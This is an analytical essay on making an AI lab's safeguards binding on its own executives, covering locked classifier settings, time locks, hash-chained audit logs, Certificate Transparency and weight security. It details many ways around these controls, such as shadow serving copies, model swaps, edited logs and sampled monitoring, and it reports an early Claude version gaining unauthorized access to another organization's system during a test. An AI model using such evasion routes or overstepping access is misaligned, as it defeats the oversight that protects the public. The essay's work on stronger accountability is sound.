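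In a complaint against Wang and Alameda's chief executive, Caroline Ellison, the SEC (2022) alleged that FTX's engineers later gave Alameda more privileges, exempting it from automatic liquidation in about May 2020 and repeatedly raising the amount it could borrow. The US derivatives regulator, the CFTC (2023), put the final limit at about $65 billion and alleged that engineers had written the liquidation exemption into the code in several ways, some of them redundant. Locking one of these switches could have left another working.

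In August 2020, Singh added an alert that would go off when FTX would otherwise have liquidated Alameda. He meant it to help Alameda by giving it time to move assets into the account. He told Wang, who replied that the alert was unlikely to be needed.

Bankman-Fried's lawyers argued that these privileges came with Alameda's role as a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell so that others can trade. Axios' *FTX co-founder Gary Wang says SBF steered privileges given to Alameda* (2023) reports that Wang partly agreed about the liquidation exemption. The reason may have been genuine in 2019, when FTX was new and Alameda was its main market maker. But the same setting later let Alameda draw on customers' money for other purposes, and by September 2022 Wang calculated that it owed $14 billion.

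FTX collapsed that November, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. The Washington Examiner's *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried* notes that he maintained at trial that he had never stolen customers' funds. An appeals court ruled against him on June 12, 2026, according to ABI's *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026).

Code review would not have prevented the exemptions. Wang and Singh built them, and Wang's duties included reviewing other people's code, so the two could have satisfied a rule that required two engineers to approve each change.

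### Ways to lock a setting

A lab can make a flag harder to change in several ways. The times below are rough estimates for a large software company:

| Lock | What an executive needs in order to loosen it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted edit rights | One person with permission, or an administrator who can grant it | Minutes |
| Signature from a second team | A willing signer, or a new key on the servers | Minutes to hours |
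| No code path that skips the classifier | Engineers who write, review and release new code | Hours to days |
| Storage that administrators can't unlock | The lock's expiry, or a service that reads a different file | Weeks or months for the expiry, minutes to hours for the different file |

*Restricted edit rights* let only a few named people change the flag. They prevent accidents and stop most employees, but an administrator can usually add a name to the list. A policy that forbids everyone to delete stored files has the same weakness. It "works until someone modifies the bucket policy", according to Barking Iguana's blog post *How to Lock Down S3 for Seven-Year WORM Compliance*.

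*A signed setting* needs the agreement of a second team. Each server holds that team's public key and ignores any setting without a valid signature. The signature has to cover the whole list of rules, or someone could add the spending rule to a list that the second team had approved without it. It should also cover a version number. Otherwise an engineer could restore an old file whose signature is still valid, such as one the second team signed to turn the classifier off for a test. If a server can't find a valid setting, it should leave the classifier on. Signed settings share a weakness with separation of duties, because both teams may work for the person who wants the change.

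*Removing the code path* means building the service so that every answer goes through the classifier and no setting can skip it. To reverse the commitment, the lab would then have to release a new version of the program, which takes longer, involves more people and has to pass any launch check like Google's. The lab would need to write the cutoff into the code too. It would no longer be able to switch off a faulty classifier in seconds during an outage.

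Vetted customers complicate this design because they need a service that can skip the classifier. The lab could give them a separate service and keep the bypass out of the program that serves the general public. A mistaken or dishonest rule in the public service could no longer exempt anyone from the classifier, although an administrator could still move customers to the separate service.

### Storage that even an administrator can't unlock

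Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a storage service called S3. Its optional Object Lock feature prevents anyone from deleting or overwriting a file for a set period. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes, which differ in almost exactly the way friction differs from resistance.

In *governance mode*, only users with a particular permission can delete a locked file or change its lock. Their request must include an explicit instruction to bypass the lock, but Amazon's web console adds that instruction automatically for anyone who has the permission. An administrator can therefore delete a locked file there, perhaps without noticing the lock.

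In *compliance mode*, nobody at the company can delete the locked file, not even the root user, who otherwise has full control of the account. Nobody can shorten the lock period or switch to the weaker mode either, though people with permission to set a lock can extend the period.

A chief executive who wants to delete a file in governance mode only has to find or appoint someone with the right permission. In compliance mode no one has that permission, because Amazon enforces the lock and the chief executive can't give orders to Amazon's engineers. This would work less well for Google DeepMind, whose parent company runs its own cloud. A lab that built similar storage on its own servers would also depend on its staff to refuse their employer's orders.

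Compliance mode protects a file, though, and a lab needs to protect the behavior of a service. Suppose the lab stores its classifier settings in a file and locks it for 90 days. Several things remain possible:

- Someone can upload a new file with the same name. Amazon keeps the old version locked, but a program that asks for the file by name normally gets the newest version.
- Someone can add a delete marker, which leaves the locked version in place but makes the storage behave in most ways as if the file were gone.
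- If the file is encrypted and someone deletes the key, the file may become unreadable, as AWS's *Object Lock considerations* warns.
- The company can delete its whole Amazon account, which is the only way to delete the locked version early.
- The lab can let the 90 days run out.

The lab could deal with the new file and the delete marker by having its servers request one exact version of the locked file, and with the missing key by preventing the servers from starting if they can't read that version. But if the version number is stored in an ordinary setting, an engineer can change it without touching the locked file. The lab would have to build the number into the program and rely on its launch check to reject any program with a different one.

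Choosing the lock period is difficult too. Object Lock allows up to 100 years, which is far too long for a classifier setting that the lab may need to improve next month. A lab could lock the file for 30 days and keep extending the lock, so that a mistake lasts a month at most. But an executive could then let the lock lapse by telling staff not to renew it, and outsiders would learn of this only if someone was checking the expiry date. Some proposals would have the chips themselves enforce a rule until an expiry date, which raises the same question about renewal.

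### Time locks

Compliance mode keeps a file locked until a date chosen in advance. The oldest time locks, on bank vaults, also opened at a fixed time, but many time locks start a countdown when someone asks for a change.

By the 1870s, banks could buy a vault door with a clock inside it. An employee wound the clock at closing time to run until morning, and the door would not open before then, even with the right combination. In January 1876, robbers in Northampton, Massachusetts, broke into a bank cashier's home, tortured him until he gave up the combinations, and emptied the vault that night. A time lock would have made the combinations useless until morning, protecting the cashier by leaving him unable to give the robbers access that night.

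A time lock on a bank vault works because robbers can't wait, but a lab executive can plan around a delay. The bank's staff also decided when the clock would run down, and could leave it unwound. Because a stopped clock could shut a bank out of its own vault, manufacturers put two or three clocks in each lock, any one of which could release it.

Blockchain time locks deal with some of these problems. Compound, a lending service on Ethereum, published a time lock that many other projects copied. Whoever controls the service must queue a change in public, and the software blocks it for at least two days. The change expires if nobody carries it out within 14 days after the delay ends. Changing the length of the delay requires the same wait.

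A lab would need requests to expire, and a rule against setting the delay to zero, as much as it would need the delay itself. Without an expiry, an executive could file a request in January to disable the classifier, then act on it without further delay at a launch in June. If an administrator could set the delay to zero, they could disable the classifier immediately afterward.

The delay only gives people time to react, and they may not use it. In April 2022 an attacker took tens of millions of dollars from Beanstalk, another Ethereum project, through its voting system. The attacker submitted a malicious proposal, and nobody stopped it during the required one-day wait, even though it was public. The attacker then borrowed enough voting tokens to pass it and returned them almost immediately.

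A lab that used a time lock would need to name the people who receive each queued change, show them how it would affect the model's responses to harmful test requests, and let at least one of them cancel it. That person should not report to the executive who requested the change.

Owners often keep a way around the delay, such as the emergency powers of Arbitrum's council, because a delay can also hold up urgent fixes. In 2021 a faulty update made Compound hand out far too many of its tokens, and its developers couldn't stop the payments right away because the fix had to go through about a week of voting and waiting. A lab could avoid some of this trouble by applying the delay only to changes that loosen a restriction.

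### The second service

Even if the flag were perfectly locked, the lab could still run another copy of the model. An engineer could copy the serving software, remove the classifier, load the same weights, and send customers' requests to the new service. In the original service, the flag would still be on, the settings file would be intact, and the time lock would show no request for a change. An auditor who looked only at the original service would find nothing wrong, even if it handled hardly any traffic.

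Besides drawing on its FTX account, Alameda received customers' money directly, because FTX told customers to send dollars to bank accounts that Alameda controlled. Some of these accounts were in the name of a subsidiary, North Dimension, whose website did not mention Alameda. According to the SEC, more than $8 billion of customer deposits reached Alameda this way. Alameda would still have received these deposits if an outside body had locked the "allow negative" setting to "off". FTX recorded the debt under "fiat@ftx.com", an internal account with no link to Alameda, and in 2022 Bankman-Fried had staff move it to the account of a person with no apparent connection to the firm.

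A lab may already run a second, less restricted service for good reasons. Anthropic runs the same underlying model as Fable and as Mythos, with different safeguards, so it can give a customer fewer restrictions by changing which service the customer can use. A lock on the classifier would need to cover the list of customers allowed into the less restricted service and the rules that direct requests to each service. The lock would be stronger if the storage system released the weights only to approved programs.

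A lab could catch changes that the locks miss by comparing the number of answers its model gives with the number its classifier checks. The SEC criticized Knight for not making a similar comparison between the orders that entered its router and the orders that left it. Suppose the model gives 50 million answers in a day, the classifier checks 46 million, and vetted customers account for 1 million of the rest. Somebody then has to explain the other 3 million. The comparison would reveal both the spending rule and a second service, even if the person making it didn't know which setting had changed.

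The total has to come from a source that the executive can't easily edit. Billing records are a good candidate, because a lab that left the second service's answers out of them usually couldn't charge for those answers. But free users and the lab's own staff aren't billed for individual answers, so the lab would need another way to count the answers they receive.

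## What do audit logs prevent, and who has to read them?

An audit log records changes to a system but doesn't stop them. An executive could still have the bioweapons classifier switched off the night before a launch, but the log can make the change hard to hide. That may be enough to deter someone who would drop the restriction only if they could do it quietly.

A typical change record gives a setting's old and new values, the time, the accounts that requested and approved the change, the servers it reached and the stated reason. Most companies keep these records as lines in a file or rows in a database, and whoever administers the database can usually edit or delete a row or pause the logging. NIST's catalogue of security controls includes protecting logs from alteration, with storage on a separate system as an extra safeguard. Separate storage helps against an engineer who controls only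 one system, but it helps less against a lab's chief executive, who has authority over the administrators of both.

### Chaining the entries

Cryptography can make such an edit detectable. The usual method gives each entry a hash, or fingerprint, that depends on the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint.

Suppose a lab logs four changes to its classifier's cutoff. As a toy fingerprint, take the previous fingerprint, multiply it by 37, add the new cutoff in hundredths, and keep the last three digits. The starting number is 7, so the first fingerprint is 37 × 7 + 50 = 309, and the second is the end of 37 × 309 + 95 = 11,528. An administrator later rewrites the second entry to hide that the cutoff was 0.95 over a launch weekend:

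| Entry | Cutoff | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 3 | 0.50 | 309 | 309 |
| May 8 | 0.95, edited to 0.50 | 528 | 483 |
| May 12 | 0.50 | 586 | 921 |
| June 20 | 0.45 | 727 | 122 |

If the administrator edits only the cutoff, the entry no longer matches its fingerprint of 528. Changing the fingerprint to 483 breaks the match on May 12, and each further correction breaks the next entry in the table. But a computer can recalculate the whole column instantly, which makes the new history consistent. Only someone who wrote down 727 in June can tell that it's false.

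With this toy formula, someone could easily invent a different history that also ended in 727. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which cover the whole record instead of one number, and nobody knows a practical way to invent a different history that gives the same result.

Someone outside the administrator's control should record the latest fingerprint. The cryptographers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed chaining records this way in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). In 1995, Surety, the company they founded, began printing a weekly fingerprint of its records in the *New York Times*. To alter past records unnoticed, Surety would have had to replace the newspapers in every library that kept them.

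### A proof with 20 hashes

A chain is slow to check because a reader has to recalculate every later step, possibly a million of them, to confirm that one old entry belongs to the history behind the latest fingerprint. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs.

A log with eight entries hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then a single root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the owner supplies the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The reader hashes entry 3, combines that hash with each of these in turn, and checks that the final result equals the root.

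A proof for a log of eight entries needs three hashes because 8 = 2³, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of a million entries needs about 20, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. With SHA-256, that is 640 bytes. A similar proof lets someone who kept last month's root confirm that the owner has only added entries since then.

A lab could also use these proofs to show an auditor one entry without revealing the rest. It would need to add a random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider could hash every plausible cutoff and see which one matched.

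### Missing entries and double logs

Audit logs don't help with events that never reach them, and Anthropic has had a failure of this kind with its biology classifiers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-minded commentary on the company's document of that name, reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, all traffic from vendors that supply human feedback on Anthropic's models ran without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. This covered about 133 million exchanges by some 50,000 people, whom only the vendors had vetted. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the traffic carried an "internal use" flag, which disabled both the classifiers and the logging of anything they would have flagged.

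Anthropic later had a model review the transcripts it had kept. Excluding deliberate safety testing, the model flagged 62 transcripts, and the company found no evidence of worrying misuse in them. Anthropic also raised its February rating of the risk from weapons that already exist, from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported this change alongside the failure.

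Counting the log entries might have helped, though a hash chain would not have, because nobody altered an entry. If the classifiers normally flagged one exchange in 100,000, they would have flagged about 1,330 of the 133 million, or roughly four a day. Anyone watching the total should have noticed that a week with none looked wrong.

An owner can also keep two logs. Suppose the lab gives its auditor a log in which the cutoff never changed and gives its board the real one. Each log has a valid root and valid proofs, so neither reader can find a fault alone. If they compare roots, they will see that the two differ. Surety's newspaper notice also dealt with this problem, since every reader saw the same number.

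### Certificate Transparency

The most successful logs of this kind are used to monitor the companies that vouch for websites. When a browser connects to a bank, it checks a certificate, a file in which one of these companies, called a certificate authority, confirms that a cryptographic key belongs to the bank's site. Browsers trust many authorities, and most of them can issue a certificate for almost any site. In 2011 a hacker broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google that somebody used to spy on people in Iran. Google had no list it could check for certificates issued in its name.

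Engineers at Google designed Certificate Transparency to provide that list. It works in four steps:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority submits it to public logs, which several organizations run.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, a promise to add the certificate to its Merkle tree, usually within a day.
3. The authority delivers the timestamps with the certificate. Chrome has required them for all newly issued certificates since 2018, and it blocks the connection if they are missing.
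4. Anyone can download the logs, check that the operators only add entries, and search for certificates that the owner of a site never requested.

The third step deals with missing entries. An authority can still issue a certificate in secret, but the certificate won't work in Chrome.

In September 2015, Google found a logged certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Thawte, a brand of the security company Symantec, had issued it during an internal test. Chrome already required this more expensive type of certificate to be logged. Symantec dismissed the employees responsible and reported 23 test certificates issued without the knowledge of the sites' owners. Google searched the logs and found more within minutes. Symantec looked again and reported another 164, along with 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered.

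Google then required Symantec to log every new certificate from June 2016. In January 2017, Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, found more improperly issued certificates in the logs. Google concluded that Symantec had failed to supervise partners who had issued at least 30,000 certificates over several years. Symantec called this exaggerated, put the number of wrongly issued certificates at 127, and said they had harmed no one.

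That disagreement made little difference to the outcome. Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificates from Symantec's existing systems, in stages that ended in October 2018, and Mozilla and Apple made similar decisions. According to Google, Symantec had issued more than 30% of valid certificates in 2015. In 2017 Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for about $950 million in cash and a stake in the buyer.

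Symantec could not choose who read the logs, and some readers had their own reasons to look. Google was protecting its name, and Ayer ran a service that monitors the logs for customers. The browser makers could also act on what readers found without permission from Symantec or a court. Without the browser makers, Ayer's discovery might have led only to an apology and another internal review.

Public logs still depend on somebody paying attention. In 2025 the internet company Cloudflare learned that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, had issued 12 unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used Cloudflare service. The first dated from February 2024. The certificates were in the public logs, which Cloudflare monitors. Cloudflare admitted that its system didn't raise alerts for certificates of this type, and that it hadn't turned on alerts for all its domains because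 it already received so many.

### Records that brokers have to keep

Securities brokers in the United States have long kept logs for a more powerful reader, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its Rule 17a-4 governs how they preserve records such as trade confirmations and business messages. According to the SEC's guide to the rule, until 2022 brokers that kept these records electronically had to use write-once storage, which nobody can edit or erase. Amazon's compliance mode, which locks a file even against the account's owner, is one way to meet that standard.

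Brokers had long seen little benefit in these copies, according to Davis Polk (2022). Many did their work in systems they updated constantly, as Dechert's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Rule 17a-4 Electronic Recordkeeping Requirement* (2022) notes, so the write-once archive was a separate store kept mainly for the regulator. The SEC therefore now also lets brokers use a system that allows changes, if it keeps a time-stamped trail of every modification and deletion, including who made it, and can re-create the original.

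Write-once storage prevents records from being altered, while the audit trail only has to reveal changes. The audit trail is more useful in daily work, but it depends on the software that writes it. The rule also doesn't require brokers to chain the entries or to give anyone outside the firm a copy of the latest fingerprint.

One weakness a lab would inherit by copying the 2022 rule is that the audit trail covers only final records. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) gives the example of a daily list of trades, for which the broker needn't keep each update made during the day. If a lab logged its classifier's settings only at midnight, someone could raise the cutoff at noon and restore it by 11 p.m., and the log wouldn't show the change.

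The other weakness is that brokers no longer need an outside party who can download their records and has promised regulators access to them. Under the new rule, one of the firm's own executives can make that promise instead (Forvis Mazars, *SEC Updates Broker Dealer Record Keeping Rules*). A named executive is easy to punish, and an outsider with access to a broker's records is a security risk. But under a similar rule, a lab worried about pressure from its own executives would lose one of the few people who didn't answer to them.

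Brokers comply mostly because the SEC can demand the records and fine them if anything is missing. In September 2022 it announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 Wall Street firms whose staff, including supervisors and senior executives, had discussed business in text messages on personal phones. The firms' archives may have been impossible to alter, but the messages were never saved there.

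### Did Grok's published prompts match what ran?

xAI has tried something close to a public log for one layer of its system. After the unauthorized change to Grok's prompt in May 2025, it put the prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and promised regular updates, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). The software behind GitHub chains each version to the one before by hash, so anyone who had downloaded an earlier copy could tell if xAI rewrote the history.

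The arrangement had its first serious test within two months, when Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. Readers of the repository found that xAI had recently added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if the evidence supported them, and they saw the company delete it. But xAI blamed the posts on a different instruction, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that this text was not in the published history. He noted that xAI was updating the repository by hand, and urged the company to publish each prompt automatically when it went live.

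By November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that xAI was regularly releasing the full text of its prompts, which was more than Google DeepMind or Meta did for their systems. The institute listed prompts for Grok 4, Grok 3, the bot on X, a feature that explains posts, and the API. The list did not include the image generator, where the limits on sexual content reportedly loosened.

xAI maintained the repository for at least six months, but it was incomplete during the most important incident. Readers learned this only because xAI quoted the missing text. In Certificate Transparency, a browser rejects a certificate that isn't in the logs, but Grok's servers evidently accepted a prompt that wasn't in the repository. To notice this, outsiders would have needed proof of what software was running.

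### What METR saw in Anthropic's records

A company can keep complete records without anyone reading them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to another organization's system in January 2026, during a cybersecurity test that a misconfiguration had connected to the open internet. The transcript stayed in storage for months. A July search of about 141,000 transcripts found three similar incidents but missed this one. Staff found it in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, so preparing for outside review exposed a gap in the company's own search.

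Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found no further cases as serious. AI can therefore read far more of a log than people can, but someone has to ask it to.

In routine monitoring of its own AI agents, Anthropic checks some traffic in full, samples some and leaves some out. It samples one broad category of internal traffic at a rate of 0.2%. At that rate, the chance of seeing at least one of *n* suspicious actions is 1 − 0.998ⁿ, which is 86% for a thousand actions but only 0.2% for a single one. Sampling can catch an agent that misbehaves persistently, but it would nearly always miss a single change to a classifier. A lab changes its classifier's settings rarely enough that someone can read every log entry for those changes.

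The public had limited means of judging this monitoring. Anthropic acknowledged that there were simple ways to disable it, but described them only in the unredacted version of its risk report to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had access to the internal version when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. Examples Anthropic withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

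That is a good argument for outside readers. The redactions had a legitimate purpose, but they also made Anthropic's monitoring look better than METR thought it was. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report about its records and did not read the records themselves.

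Access has since improved. According to a Japanese news report (Akinai, 2026), Anthropic said on October 15 that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and Anthropic has no veto over their risk analysis. It can still redact confidential facts. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could speed up competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material, which is much better than a silent omission.

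Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on evaluators' judgment when other people can't see the reasons for it. Her objection is strongest for broad questions, such as whether a model might turn on its developers, because experts can interpret the same evidence differently. Checking whether a cutoff was 0.50 or 0.95 on May 8 takes much less judgment, so a trusted reader could report the answer without publishing the log.

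A more damaging criticism, from SE Gyges (2026) in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it and that some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR does the reading, as Google did with Symantec, but lacks Google's power to impose consequences. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, has more formal standing. Mowshowitz notes that the trust could have requested an outside review of the August risk report but hadn't.

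### A log for the bioweapons classifier

A lab that promised to run its classifier on all general traffic could record the following:

| What the lab records | What a reader could catch |
|---|---|
| The complete settings before and after each change, including exemptions and the routes to the model | A rule that exempts customers who spend more than $1 million |
| The share of a fixed set of harmful test requests that the classifier blocked before and after | A large loosening described as a "latency fix" |
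| Who requested and approved the change, their reasons, and any emergency override | Repeated "emergencies" just before launches |
| Changes to the list of approvers and to the log's own software | The replacement of someone who refused |
| Daily totals of answers given, answers checked and answers flagged | A second service without the classifier, or a classifier that has stopped working |

The lab would add the daily totals to the log even when nothing had changed, so that a missing entry would be a warning. A reader could check the totals against billing records.

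The lab could make the log difficult to skip by borrowing the third step of Certificate Transparency. The lab's servers would load new classifier settings only with a signed receipt from the log, and an outside organization would run the log and hold the signing key. An executive could still order engineers to remove that check from the servers' software, but that order would be much more conspicuous than a request to change one number.

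At least three parties should hold copies: the board committee responsible for safety, an outside evaluator, and an organization that the lab doesn't pay, such as a university or a regulator. They would compare roots every day, and the lab would publish the root so that anyone could keep it. The full entries should stay with the copy holders, because a list of what the classifier misses would help someone trying to build a weapon. The public could see how many changes had loosened the restriction each month.

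Cloudflare's experience suggests that the copy holders should not receive an alert for every entry. It would probably be enough to alert them immediately when a change lowers the share of harmful requests blocked, adds an exemption or replaces an approver, and to have them read the full log once a month. One named person at each organization should have to reply to each alert.

Some of the people who read the logs also need a way to impose consequences on the lab for breaking a promise. A board committee with the power to halt releases could do so, and a hospital or bank could insist on a contract that lets it leave without penalty if the lab loosens the restriction without notice. Anthropic's plan to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for concerning behavior by insiders, including its human staff, would produce much of the necessary evidence. The plan, as Mowshowitz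 quotes it, doesn't specify who would receive a finding about the chief executive.

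## Do controls on model weights bind the lab that owns them?

Even if a lab locks its classifier's settings and logs every change to them, someone can still load the model's weights onto a server without one. Labs guard their weights more closely than almost anything else they own, so controls on the weights might seem the natural way to prevent this.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported more than 100 new security controls. To access the weights, an employee must log in with a physical security key and give a reason, and a second person must authorize the request at that moment. The permission then expires automatically. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It allows only approved programs to run on company devices and requires extra reviews for some changes to sensitive code,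 though Claude helps review the routine ones. The company was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls.

OpenAI describes similar protections for unreleased weights. It encrypts them in storage and in transit, requires several people to approve access, and logs that access in detail. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the highest danger level OpenAI defines for hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stronger encryption and other weight protections, isolated test environments and more monitoring. OpenAI also paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. These requirements restricted OpenAI's own staff, but OpenAI had written them and could decide when the work met them.

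### RAND's five security levels

The US research organization RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on which attackers a system at each level should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic security practices |
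| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | All copies of the weights on a few monitored systems |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, encryption while the weights are in use |
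| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

In 2024 RAND judged that no lab could yet reach SL5. Its later proposal, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, describes facilities that could reach it with proven technology, including links that carry data in only one direction. The facilities would have fixed software and limited connections, so they would suit national security work better than a public chatbot. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written with help from frontier labs and government partners, starts with steps that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and buying hardware.

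RAND counts disgruntled employees among insider threats, but none of its security levels is designed to stop a chief executive who wants to change the company's own product. A few measures RAND recommends at SL4 come close. Labs would vet their investors and other people with influence, and the security team could refuse compromises that others in the company want. But these measures are meant to keep the weights from leaking.

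### How a limit on outgoing data works

A frontier model's weights can fill terabytes, while its answers are short. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, and a data center sends out 50 million answers of about 4 kilobytes each per day, or 200 gigabytes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy the weights in about 27 minutes. If the lab caps outgoing traffic at 1% above the usual amount, the thief can take only 2 gigabytes a day, so copying the weights would take 1,000 days.

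A thief could speed this up by rounding the numbers in the weights, which might shrink the file to a quarter of its size without ruining the model and so cut the time to 250 days. If ten such data centers hold the same weights, the thief could take a different tenth from each and finish in 25 days. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought they were incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to it. Anthropic called its own limits preliminary, but said that building them had already forced it to work out how data was leaving its systems.

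None of this slows down an executive who wants to remove the classifier. Removing it leaves the weights in the data center and barely changes how much text the model sends out. Two-party access doesn't help much either. An engineer can change the classifier's cutoff without touching the weights, and one who sets up a second service on an executive's orders can give a business reason and find a colleague to approve it. Labs also have to move weights for legitimate reasons, such as adding a cloud provider, so somebody at the lab must be able to lift the limit on outbound data.

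### The May 2025 edit

Anthropic narrowed its promise to protect against insiders on May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4 under its new security standard. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) had promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promised protection only from "basic" insiders, meaning people with no access to systems that process model weights. Anyone who had such access, or could request it for a limited time, now counted as a "sophisticated" insider, and the standard no longer required protection against them.

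Anthropic called this "a minor revision". It said the standard was meant to stop large numbers of people from using an unguarded model to make weapons, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely than theft to allow this. It also said that relatively few employees might be capable of stealing the weights. For models that could automate AI research, it was more worried about the AI systems sabotaging work inside the company.

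The argument about jailbreaks is reasonable, but a thief might want the weights for another purpose, such as selling them, and they could spread from there. Criminals could also hack an employee who has access, so weaker protection against insiders may mean weaker protection against outsiders. RAND includes insiders in SL3, so a lab could meet Anthropic's revised standard without reaching SL3.

The policy required Anthropic's board to approve the edit, but outsiders can't tell whether the company relaxed the standard because it was unnecessary or because the company wasn't going to meet it in time. Either way, an executive who can request access to the weights is a sophisticated insider under the new definition.

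### The dispute over whether Anthropic met its standard

In November 2025, on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host its models, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking even its revised policy. Anthropic still promised protection against corporate espionage teams, but its models ran in data centers belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it in AI. Habryka wrote that, with a senior executive's approval, an espionage team at one of these companies would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could extract the weights. He estimated a roughly 6% chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

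Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied the standard in all its deployment environments, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, said the May edit put this threat out of scope. He took "insiders" to include people at partner companies with authorized access, and he also doubted that executives at those companies would support such a theft.

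Habryka answered that nearly everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that the broader reading covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers of the policy would expect 50 to 100. Karnofsky thought Anthropic's staff would outnumber the outsiders who met the definition. But he had been thinking of people authorized to access the weights, while the footnote referred to people with access to systems that process the weights. He said he wasn't sure why the footnote did so, "even after asking around", and that he would push for a clearer version.

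Another commenter pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that none of its staff can read customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group had examined the design and found no gaps. Habryka replied that a moderately skilled team with unlimited access to the hardware could probably still get the weights, and that Anthropic had published a paper calling for protections most data centers lacked.

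Nobody alleged a theft, and Anthropic had good reason to keep the details of its defenses private, so the exchange couldn't settle whether the company was complying. It did show that the promise depended heavily on the meaning of one word. When the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic's chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided what it meant.

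Habryka wasn't sure that good security at Anthropic would benefit the world. He called bad cybersecurity "the poor man's auditing agreement", because others can steal a model and check whether it is dangerous. He agreed that this was a terrible way to audit anyone. But better protection against theft gives the owner more exclusive control over the model.

### Changing the model without stealing it

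Someone can also remove a safeguard by altering the weights. Banerjee and Aarne (*AI Integrity*, 2026) argue that governments and companies pay too little attention to integrity, which they define as freedom from secret or unauthorized modifications. A quiet reversal can violate integrity even when a chief executive orders it, because an authorized change can still be secret.

One attack they describe is a model swap, in which an attacker trains an altered version of the model and replaces the original with it. A lab under pressure could do this with a version trained to refuse less. The classifier would still be on, and no weights would leave the data center.

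To catch a swap, Banerjee and Aarne suggest recording a hash of the approved weights and regularly comparing it with the hash of the model serving users, ideally through hardware. They would also require several people to authorize each release and an independent check that the lab deployed the approved version. Detecting a swap is much harder during training, because the weights keep changing and there is no fixed hash to compare them with. The comparison also checks only the hashed files. If a lab hashes the weights but not the classifier and its settings, the comparison will succeed even with the classifier switched off.

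Unlike most writers on AI security, Banerjee and Aarne examine executives as a distinct threat. They write that senior leaders "often have override authority on security controls" and can present unusual access as a business need or influence internal reviews. They cite Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as precedents. Their main fear is that an executive will train a very powerful model to be secretly loyal to them, which would be far worse than removing a classifier. But in both cases, comparing hashes helps only if the executive can't edit the list of approved hashes.

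### A key the lab can't use alone

To bind its owner, a control would have to stop the lab from running the weights without the safeguard, and someone outside the lab would have to hold part of that control. Encryption could make this possible:

1. The lab encrypts the weights, so that nobody can use the file without a key.
2. It splits the key into five shares, any three of which are enough to rebuild it, and gives some of them to outside organizations.
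3. When a server starts, a chip inside it reports which software it is running, including the classifier. This is called remote attestation.
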